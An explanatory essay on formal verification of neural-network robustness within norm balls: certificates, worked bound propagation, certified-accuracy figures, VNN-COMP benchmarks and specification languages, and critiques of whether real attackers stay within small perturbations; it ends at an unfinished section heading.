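# Norm-ball robustness and the real-world requirements of neural networks

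## What does a norm-ball certificate prove?

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in some set, not just on the inputs someone tested. Much of the field goes back to a discovery of the early 2010s. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) recounts, Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently found that small, deliberate changes to an input can flip the label an accurate network gives it. With images, the change can be too slight for a person to see. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

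In response to this discovery, verifiers, the programs that produce the proofs, mostly try to prove that the network's label stays the same throughout a small region of fixed size around a single example. The region is called a norm ball, and a successful proof is called a certificate. Critics doubt that this is the right thing to prove about a system that will steer a car or read a medical scan. Judging their case requires knowing exactly what a certificate proves, which is more than it sounds in some ways and less in others.

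### Networks, distances and balls

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a network as a function from one list of numbers to another. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset receives 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 grey image, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It returns ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the largest score is the label. Nobody can formally state, and so prove, that the label is always correct, because there is no mathematical definition of "a picture of a seven". Albarghouthi notes that one can still define some properties that a good network ought to have. Of these, researchers have studied robustness to small changes the most.

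"Small" needs a measure of distance, and three are in common use. Suppose someone brightens every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1.

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the distance is 0.1.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.
- The l0 norm counts the pixels that changed, so the distance is 784. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count.)

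Suppose instead that only one pixel changes, from black to white. The l-infinity, l2 and l0 distances are then all 1, which is the maximum l-infinity distance on this scale. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains the brightened image but not this one, while an l2 ball of radius 1 does the opposite, so the choice of norm determines which changes a certificate covers.

With a norm and a radius, epsilon, in hand, the definition takes one line. A network f is locally robust at an input x if

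for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ epsilon, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x),

where argmax picks out the class with the largest score. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write it this way. Others, including De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, put the label recorded in the dataset on the right-hand side, so that an image which the network gets wrong fails automatically. The two versions come apart only on misclassified images, but there they come apart completely.

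Both versions are instances of a more general form. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe a specification as a precondition P on inputs and a postcondition Q on outputs. The network meets it if Q(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. For local robustness, P is "x lies in the ball" and Q is "the original class still has the top score". Verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, and the property holds exactly when none exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual competition's specification file describes the counterexample directly, as an input in the box for which another class has the top score.

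### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs is enough to show how such a search can end in a proof. Let ReLU be the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and let the network compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

margin = h1 − h2 + 0.1

The margin is the score of class A minus the score of class B, so the label is A whenever the margin is positive. At x = (0.6, 0.2), h1 is 0.4, h2 is 0 and the margin is 0.5. A certificate at epsilon requires the margin to be positive everywhere in the l-infinity ball around x, which in two dimensions is a square with sides of length 2 × epsilon.

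The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number with a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the bottom of the range for each input with a positive weight and the top for each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value.

With epsilon = 0.1, x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. So x1 − x2 is at least 0.2, and h1 is too. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 is at most 0, so h2 is exactly 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.3 at every point in the square, which certifies the network at this input for epsilon = 0.1.

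With epsilon = 0.2, the same arithmetic no longer gives a certificate. x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x2 between 0 and 0.4. The difference x1 − x2 can fall to 0, so h1 is at least 0, and x1 + x2 − 1 can rise to 0.2, so h2 is at most 0.2. The bound on the margin is 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. A negative bound does not show that any input has a negative margin, and in this case none does. The bound is too low because it combines the minimum of h1, at (0.4, 0.4), with the maximum of h2, at (0.8, 0.4), and no input is at both points. Interval arithmetic does not account for h1 and h2 depending on the same x1 and x2. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this problem with the same two expressions, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. In its example, the interval is twice as wide as the true range, and the excess grows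 with the depth of the network.

One remedy is to track formulas in x1 and x2 instead of only ranges. The CROWN family of methods does this by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. Over this square, x1 − x2 is never negative, so h1 equals x1 − x2, while the upper line for h2 is 0.25 × (x1 + x2 − 0.4). Substituting these gives a margin of at least 0.75 × x1 − 1.25 × x2 + 0.2, whose lowest value is 0, at (0.4, 0.4). This improves on −0.1 but is still not a proof, because a margin of zero is a tie.

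Splitting finishes the job. Either x1 + x2 − 1 is negative or it is not.

- If it is negative or zero, h2 is 0, and the margin is at least 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.
- If it is zero or more, then x1 has to be at least 0.6, because x2 is at most 0.4, and x2 has to be at least 0.2, because x1 is at most 0.8. On this smaller square x1 − x2 is at least 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1.

Both halves are positive, so the certificate also holds at epsilon = 0.2. Here 0.1 is also the true minimum, which the network attains at (0.4, 0.4). The second half is positive only because the assumption about the sign shrinks the ranges of x1 and x2. Without that assumption, the intervals would give −0.1 again.

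### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. All the methods above are sound, because each of their bounds errs on the pessimistic side. Plain intervals and straight-line bounds are nonetheless incomplete: when the bound is too loose, the verifier can only return "unknown". A complete verifier always reaches a verdict, given enough time. It either proves the property or produces a counterexample. In the toy network, a complete verifier run at epsilon = 0.4 could return (0.6, 0.6), where h1 is 0, h2 is 0.2 and the margin is −0.1. (The label first comes under threat at epsilon = 0.35, where the margin touches zero.)

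Complete verification can be slow. The usual method, branch and bound, computes quick bounds and, if they don't settle the question, splits on the sign of a ReLU's input and repeats. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce a billion. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. In practice people set a time limit (De Palma's is 600 seconds per image), so even a verifier that is complete in theory often returns "unknown".

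Another method avoids search by bounding how fast the margin can change. If the margin changes at most K times as fast as the input, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, then a margin of m guarantees the label out to a distance of m/K. In the toy network, each layer can at most double a change measured in l-infinity, so K is at most 4, and the margin of 0.5 certifies every radius below 0.125. This is much less than the true radius of 0.35, but computing it takes only one run of the network and one division. For ordinary deep networks, the layer-by-layer estimate of K is far too high to give a useful radius, so researchers build networks whose layers each have a constant of 1 by design.

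A certificate from any of these methods is usually a theorem about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network that runs on a chip rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or vanish depending on the details of the rounding. Le and Cao cite a benchmark built to provoke such errors, on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Such a certificate is therefore not strictly a proof about the network on the chip, though the gap is narrow and engineers know what closing it would involve.

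### How much can verifiers certify today?

The standard score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate at a stated epsilon. Each score applies only to its epsilon. Most of the l-infinity figures below come from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*; the ImageNet figure comes from De Palma. The l2 figures come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, who trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

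| Test images | Norm and epsilon | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | l-infinity, 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% |
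| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 40.39% in the table belongs to SortNet, an older 1-Lipschitz design that Melis and colleagues include for comparison. Their own ReLU network reaches 35.84%. The 81.7% depends on extra training images from a generative model, and the best figure at that radius without them is 73.2%.

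Figures for different norms are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and an l2 budget of 36/255 allows someone to change one of them by 36 steps of 1/255, or all of them by about two thirds of a step each. The l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 allows every number to change by 8 steps, which is an l2 distance about twelve times that budget.

Handwritten digits are close to a solved problem. On the shrunken ImageNet photographs, verifiers can certify only about one image in seven, even against an invisible change of one brightness step per pixel. The column for unaltered images shows that the larger radius also reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. At that radius, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 45% of them, and nobody would choose to deploy a network with that error rate.

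Such scores can vary widely with the random seed. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. Test accuracy barely changed, but at epsilon = 0.007 the certified share averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. They conclude that improvements of a few points in the literature are unconvincing, which seems too strong to me without qualification.

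Their networks were trained in the ordinary way, without any step to make verification easier, and an image counted as a failure if the verifier ran out of time on it. De Palma repeated training designed for certification six times on each benchmark, and the 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy were no wider than half a point either way. The large swings occurred in networks that had not been prepared for verification.

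### Proof and survival

Most claims of robustness are based on testing with attacks rather than on proofs. A researcher runs the best available search for adversarial examples and counts the images for which the search finds none. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. It works well against known attacks but doesn't guarantee robustness against new ones. Brau and colleagues describe a long series of defences that looked strong until someone improved the attack.

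A network can withstand attacks on far more images than a verifier can certify. De Palma trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially and ran AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, within an l-infinity radius of 2/255. The network kept the correct label on 73.26% of test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, an adversarially trained network from Melis and colleagues withstood AutoAttack on 41.99% of images, and the verifier certified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each.

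These numbers do not show that the networks are fragile, because a low certified accuracy may instead mean that a network is hard to analyse. Attacks give an upper limit on the share of images at which local robustness holds, and certificates give a lower limit. For an adversarially trained network, the true share could lie almost anywhere between them. Certified training narrows the range by making the network easier to analyse. De Palma's certified counterpart withstood AutoAttack on 70.71% of images and was certified on 64.4% of the first 500. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.55%, compared with 88.23% for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the corresponding accuracies were 55.13% and 78.16%.

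Randomized smoothing offers a weaker guarantee for networks that are too large or complex to analyse. It builds a new classifier that runs the original network on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the class with the most votes. If one class wins by a wide enough majority, no perturbation of the input within an l2 radius of sigma × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the winning class. Here sigma is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious lower estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

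The experiments in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) use sigma = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image, and allow a 0.001 chance that the estimate of p is too high. With p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. A unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.8, because 10,000 samples cannot establish that p is exactly 1. If p is below one half, the classifier abstains. The method is attractive because it treats the network as a black box, but the certificate holds only with high probability and covers the voting classifier, not the original network.

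### What the certificate leaves open

None of these proofs uses the true label. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Suppose that the toy input (0.6, 0.2) really belonged to class B. The same arithmetic would then be a valid proof that the network gives the wrong answer across the whole square. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking predictions against the labels in the test set, but there are no labels to check against when the network is in use. Even when the network labels x correctly, the proof extends that label to every neighbour, including any whose true label differs.

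The certificate implies nothing about inputs outside the ball. The toy network is certified at epsilon = 0.2 and fails at 0.36, but the same certificate would also hold if the network never failed. De Palma cautions that a high certified accuracy at a fixed l-infinity radius does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change, or to the same kind of change around an input from a markedly different source. A certified accuracy of 65% describes only the test images used to compute it, so each new camera image needs its own certificate. A 1-Lipschitz network allows that certificate to be computed in a single pass, while branch and bound, by De Palma's own account, is too slow to run on each input in real time.

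## Why is this the property that verifiers most often check?

The property grew out of an observed failure of neural networks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the focus on small changes back to the adversarial examples that Szegedy's group found. When a network relabels a photograph after such a change, we can tell without a theory of vision that it has made a mistake, because the altered photograph shows the same thing as the original and should keep its known label.

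A dataset gives the right answer at a finite number of inputs. If a small enough change never alters what a picture shows, then each labelled picture also fixes the right answer for the infinitely many unlabelled pictures around it. The norm ball turns this into a requirement that the network give the right answer throughout a small region around each labelled picture. Cordeiro and colleagues reach the same requirement by a different argument. They argue that a network only has to behave well on the inputs it will actually meet, but that in most cases nobody can define that set mathematically. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions, one around each example in the training data.

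Worries about security made the subject popular, and many papers proposed defences against small changes to inputs. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues described the contests in most of those papers as "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. One of these critics, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written Szegedy's original paper, which helped start the field. The group still accepted that there were good reasons to study the phenomenon that had nothing to do with attackers.

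### A requirement for every network

Verification researchers had a different reason to adopt the property. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) starts from the difficulty of getting any specification at all. Engineers can work out requirements by hand for each new system, or they can look for properties that are desirable in every network. Robustness is one such property, because nobody wants a tiny change in the input to cause a large change in the output. It also covers inputs that appeared in neither the training data nor the tests, where engineers know least about what a network will do.

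Someone who knows nothing about roads or aircraft can write most of a useful specification for a network that deals with them, but somebody still has to choose epsilon. Katz and colleagues point out that the right value differs from one input to the next. An input deep inside the region of one class should tolerate a large change, while a tiny epsilon may be acceptable for an input near the border with another class. Knowing where those borders should lie takes knowledge of the application, so an expert is still needed to choose epsilon. But because it is a single number, it is easy to fill in without thinking about it.

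The same paper considers global robustness as a way round this. For any two inputs in a large region that lie within a set distance of each other, the network's scores for each class must differ by less than a set tolerance. One specification then covers the whole region rather than the area around one example, and inputs near a border cause less trouble because the label may change as long as the scores change gradually. Global robustness takes more computation to prove because the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. In 2017, the paper's verifier, Reluplex, could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

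Part of that gap comes from the size of the region. Inside a small ball, the input to most ReLUs never changes sign, so a verifier doesn't need to split on those ReLUs. This is why the toy network of the previous section needed a split at epsilon = 0.2 but not at 0.1. Local robustness is therefore one of the easiest properties to verify, and it gets easier as the ball shrinks.

Katz and colleagues compromised by keeping the single example but limiting the change in scores to a set tolerance, instead of forbidding a change of label. They tested this at five arbitrary inputs to a network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with the radius fixed at 0.018. Three of the five inputs passed with a tolerance of 0.01, and all five passed with a tolerance of 0.03, though one of those proofs took more than ten hours without parallel computing. They did not base the radius or the tolerance on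 the requirements of flight, and they list how to choose both as an open problem.

### Three kinds of property

Robustness is one of many things a verifier can check. Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties into three kinds.

- Geometric properties depend on how the data are laid out in space and not on what they mean. Local robustness is the main example. Another is local equivalence, which requires two networks, such as an original and a retrained version, to give similar outputs for the same input.
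- Hyperproperties require a guarantee for any input, not just for inputs close to the data. Global robustness belongs here. So does a newer variant that tolerates a change of label, but only for inputs close to the network's decision boundary.
- Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs and outputs stand for, like the rules that engineers wrote for the collision-avoidance system. They usually take the form of permitted ranges.

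### What the competition's benchmarks require

The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, offer one way to check how far local robustness dominates. Teams propose the benchmarks. Each is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of one network, one specification and a time limit. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track otherwise. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks.

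The table below counts each benchmark in one row, based on what its proposers write about its specifications. Benchmarks in the first row require the network's answer to stay correct under every change within a norm ball around a dataset example, with the norm measured on the network's own inputs. Benchmarks in the second row require the same for a perturbation set of some other shape or origin.

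| What the specifications require | Benchmarks, 2025 | Benchmarks, 2026 | Instances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer throughout a norm ball | 7 | 8 | 975 |
| Same answer throughout another perturbation set | 3 | 3 | 1,252 |
| A rule from the application | 5 | 5 | 532 |
| A property of a controller | 3 | 3 | 152 |
| Mainly a test of the verifiers | 4 | 4 | 312 |
| No description published | 3 | 7 | 395 |
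| Total | 25 | 30 | 3,618 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The l-infinity ball is explicit in three of the seven norm-ball benchmarks from 2025 (ViT, VGGNet16 and Traffic Signs Recognition) and only implied in the other four (CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, CORA and Yolo). Yolo also involves object detection rather than image classification. A Collins Aerospace benchmark on predicting how long an aircraft component will last mixes local robustness with rules about how the prediction should behave, and it counts here as a rule from the application. Relusplitter takes specifications from four older benchmarks and makes the networks harder to analyse, so it counts as a test of verifiers, though it could fit another category.

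By this count, the norm ball is the most common single requirement but well short of a majority. It accounts for 7 of 25 benchmarks in 2025, only 3 of them in the regular track, and 8 of 30 in 2026. Excluding the verifier tests and the undescribed benchmarks raises the shares to 7 of 18 and 8 of 19. Local robustness with any perturbation set accounts for a majority of these remaining benchmarks, at 10 of 18 and 11 of 19. Its share of the 2026 instances is higher still, but 1,080 of those instances come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, which is about classifying sentences.

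The competition invites a variety of proposals, so it probably understates how common the norm ball is in everyday research. Albarghouthi's textbook calls robustness the most studied property. One of the competition's proposals offers a benchmark on sheared handwritten digits because researchers more commonly investigate "handcrafted perturbations", such as norm balls. Another, for cersyve, which verifies safety certificates for controllers, says that most existing benchmarks cover only a small neighbourhood of the data or some of the possible states.

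The competition also leaves out requirements on closed-loop systems, in which a network's outputs affect its later inputs. Sasaki and colleagues, reporting in 2026 on a sister competition for control systems, explain that VNN-COMP concentrates on open-loop specifications, which concern what a network computes from a given input. Their own category covers closed-loop systems. The low count for control in the table therefore does not mean that few people work on it.

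### A supply of problems at any difficulty

Judging by the benchmark descriptions, the norm ball is also popular because it makes good test problems. One template can turn any labelled dataset into thousands of specifications. For a 2026 benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, Konstantin Kaulen paired each of six networks with 10,000 test images to get 60,000 verification tasks. The leading verifier failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds. Kaulen then picked 60 tasks for the competition, spread over four bands of difficulty. The collision-avoidance benchmark, by comparison, has ten properties, and its proposers get 186 instances by checking some of them on all 45 of its networks.

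Benchmark designers can adjust the difficulty of a problem by changing epsilon. The ViT benchmark sets epsilon to 1/255 and leaves out every image that a simple method can verify or an attack can break. The Traffic Signs benchmark takes three images for each of its networks and tests each image at five values of epsilon. These are sensible ways to compare verifiers, but they mean that the images and epsilon values reflect what is hard for today's verifiers rather than what a car's camera will encounter.

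Benchmarks closer to an application are also shaped by what verifiers can handle. MetaRoom covers small movements of a robot's camera, which are a realistic concern, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, checks real engineering limits on voltage and power flow. However, its proposers set the size of the changes in demand and the allowed violation by testing whether an attack easily found a counterexample, and they concede that the changes do not exactly match physical laws. A specification based on a domain-specific rule can still be unrealistic if its numbers come from the verifier's limits.

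### What the specification language could express

Since 2021 the competition has required specifications in a language called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, each input number has a name such as X0 or X1, each output has a name such as Y0, and the specification is a list of conditions on them. An l-infinity ball is easy to write in this format because it is just a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The language covers only linear arithmetic, so it can't express an l2 ball, which involves squares.

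Cordeiro and colleagues list other limitations. A specification could refer to only one network at a time and not to anything inside it, so hyperproperties needed special tooling. It also couldn't refer to a dataset, so someone who wanted robustness at every test image had to write out the limits for each one. A requirement that takes one line of mathematics became a couple of thousand lines of text for a single small image.

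Proposers with other requirements worked around the limits by changing the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark tests whether a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a simpler linear model. That condition links outputs to inputs, so its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs into the outputs. The power-grid team needed sines and cosines for its electrical equations and built them into the network as extra layers. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to the related practice of merging several networks into one file before verification, because the verifier then analyses a different file from the one that runs in practice.

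The specification language can explain only part of why verifiers most often check norm-ball robustness. Katz and colleagues had argued for robustness years before the competition adopted VNN-LIB, and the collision-avoidance rules are also ranges on inputs, which version 1.0 could easily express. But version 1.0 discouraged requirements that compare two inputs, two networks, or an input with an output. For example, the simple requirement that a predicted braking distance never fall as speed rises involves two runs of the same network.

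Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues set out in 2026, removes most of these obstacles. A specification now begins by declaring one or more networks, each of which can have several inputs and outputs. It can state that two declarations refer to the same network, as a rule about rising speed or global robustness requires. It can also state that they refer to two networks with the same structure but different weights, as when an engineer compares a network before and after retraining. Specifications can set conditions on values inside a network, too. Every declaration gives the type of number involved, and anyone writing a specification who accepts a proof about exact real numbers, instead of the rounded ones on a chip, has to say so. The language formally defines what each specification means, and Roy and colleagues used a proof assistant to check that this definition is consistent.

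Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick, but so far people have mostly used it to rewrite old requirements. All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both versions. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, were available solely in version 2.0, and they contributed 200 of the 3,618 instances. The organisers have not yet published descriptions of these four, but their names suggest cruise control, a network with several types of input, and comparisons between runs or versions of the collision-avoidance networks. The only other new benchmark that year, Kaulen's, tests ordinary l-infinity robustness.

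Version 2.0 still has no way to refer to a dataset. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, do, and CAISAR can translate its specifications for many verifiers. Even in these languages, the dataset supplies only the centres of the balls, and whoever writes the specification still has to choose epsilon.

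## Do real attackers stay inside the ball?

Anyone who chooses epsilon to protect a network from attack assumes that the attacker will start with an ordinary input and change it by no more than epsilon. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers fit that description. They found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules for the attacker. The attacker receives a random input from the data, may add any change whose norm is at most epsilon, and wins if the network mislabels the result. A certificate at a correctly labelled input proves that the attacker cannot win from that input.

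These rules stop the attacker from choosing the starting input and from moving far from it. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five groups by what they can submit, and looked for a realistic example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None that they found compelling |
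| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Getting past face-recognition cameras into a place that has banned you, while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement |
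| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The boxing pirates crop the picture, put a large border round it or film a television screen. Their viewers can see the difference but don't mind, because they want the stream to stay up. In the face-recognition example, the guards don't know who is on the banned list, so any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face will do. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Malware writers don't need to stay close to an original either, because they can submit any program that runs and does its damage.

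The first row is the closest match to the norm ball, and Gilmer and colleagues could not fill it. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could detect. Many attackers would benefit from being harder to notice, since they could deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But if no undetectable change works, they can make a more visible one or start from a different input. A proof that rules out the undetectable changes takes away only one of their options. (A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice, which is the subject of the next section.)

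### The stop sign

Papers on defences often motivate their work with a story about a vandal who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. The best-known physical version of this attack used stickers that anyone could see. The vandal doesn't need to be subtle, and could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, which is hard to achieve with a subtle perturbation. Signs already get knocked over, and Gilmer and colleagues include a photograph of one.

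Signs also blow down, and some junctions lack signs they should have. Designers therefore have to make a car safe when a sign is missing, and much of that work also protects against a sign that the network misreads. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misreads ordinary signs more often is not clearly an improvement.

Other attack scenarios in the literature have similar problems. A driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it only makes it more likely that a person will review the photograph. A forged cheque that fools the bank's scanner still has to match what a teller sees. An impostor at a guarded entrance needs a disguise good enough for the guard, and that disguise would probably fool the camera too.

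In these examples, subtlety helps an attacker when a person sees the input and would react to anything odd, but does not check the machine's answer. A person who does check the answer will undo a trick that works only on the machine, and if nobody sees the input, the attacker has no reason to be subtle.

### Changing the background

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, a network that Aleksander Madry's group had trained adversarially for an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Many researchers had tried to break it within that radius and failed. Gilmer's group instead considered an attacker who wants to post a compromising picture of someone despite an automatic filter. The picture must still show the victim, but it can look altered. Likewise, an altered MNIST digit must stay legible.

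They counted as foreground every pixel within two steps of a bright one (above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1) and let the attacker set the other pixels freely. The network's robustness fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This attack required no access to the network's weights, design or training data, and the median number of tries before the network made an error was six.

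Neither result contradicts the network's robustness at 0.3, because turning a black background pixel white changes it by 1. A larger epsilon would not help, because at 0.5 every l-infinity ball contains the same uniformly grey image, so no network can give the right label throughout the balls around both a three and a seven. The experiment covers one defence on one simple dataset, and Gilmer's group expected the outcome, but it shows that an attacker with no expertise could beat the best available defence by ignoring the perturbation limit it was built for.

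### Attacks that change nothing

An attacker may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes that the network gets it wrong. If the network's error rate is e and the attacker can keep trying with fresh inputs, the first error takes 1/e tries on average. That is 100 tries at an error rate of 1%, and about two for the CIFAR-10 network in the first section's table that misclassifies 45% of unaltered photographs.

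A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy therefore makes this attack easier. Gilmer's group list eleven papers whose defences lowered ordinary accuracy, and they conclude that we should assume such a loss makes a system less secure. This assumption holds for an attacker who can use any input that works, but less clearly for one who must get one particular picture past a filter.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a signed passage, objecting that the test sets in academic benchmarks do not represent deployment either. For security, the share of inputs on which a network errs usually matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other networks. Goodfellow's example is the fast gradient sign method, which computes the direction to change each pixel to raise the network's error fastest, then takes one step in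 that direction. Each starting image yields one altered image, so the altered images fill no volume in the space of possible inputs. Yet most undefended networks get them wrong, and an attacker can produce one whenever it is useful.

Goodfellow would weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often each kind of input turns up. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, and the network is right on a share a of ordinary inputs and r of attacked ones, its overall accuracy is

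(1 − p) × a + p × r.

As an illustration, the paper reproduces a comparison of three networks by Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Goodfellow. One defended network beat the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and stayed inside the assumed norm ball. The other defended network was never the best choice.

De Palma trained two CIFAR-10 networks for a radius of 2/255, one adversarially and one for certification. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on both ordinary and attacked images, so the same formula favors it for every value of p. But many of the other network's answers come with a proof, which also covers attacks stronger than the ones De Palma ran. These proofs justify the lower accuracy only if such attackers exist and stay inside the ball.

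### What attackers have done

The most direct study of this question is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The team found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI systems, that they could trace to adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the phishing pages that the team examined were unlike anything in the training data. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, Apruzzese's team found that attackers had cropped images, masked parts of them and stretched logos in a set of 100 evasive pages.

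These data include only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the experts would not have seen an attack that caused a high-confidence error. Incident databases have a similar gap, because unnoticed attacks are not reported. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, and that skilled people have methods that take little of either. This argument does not depend on incident reports. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so query counts alone don't show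 how much time people spent. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of them gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

Later work mostly points the same way, though not all of it is independent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese for this claim. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. *Do Not Overestimate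 Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks that rely only on querying a model. Research papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less successful against commercial cloud services.

Whether attackers stay inside the ball depends on what they change, not on whether they use gradients to find the change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, without computing gradients. Such an attacker could also search a norm ball, though less efficiently. An attacker who does use gradients could design a large, obvious sticker that falls outside the ball.

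### What phishers change

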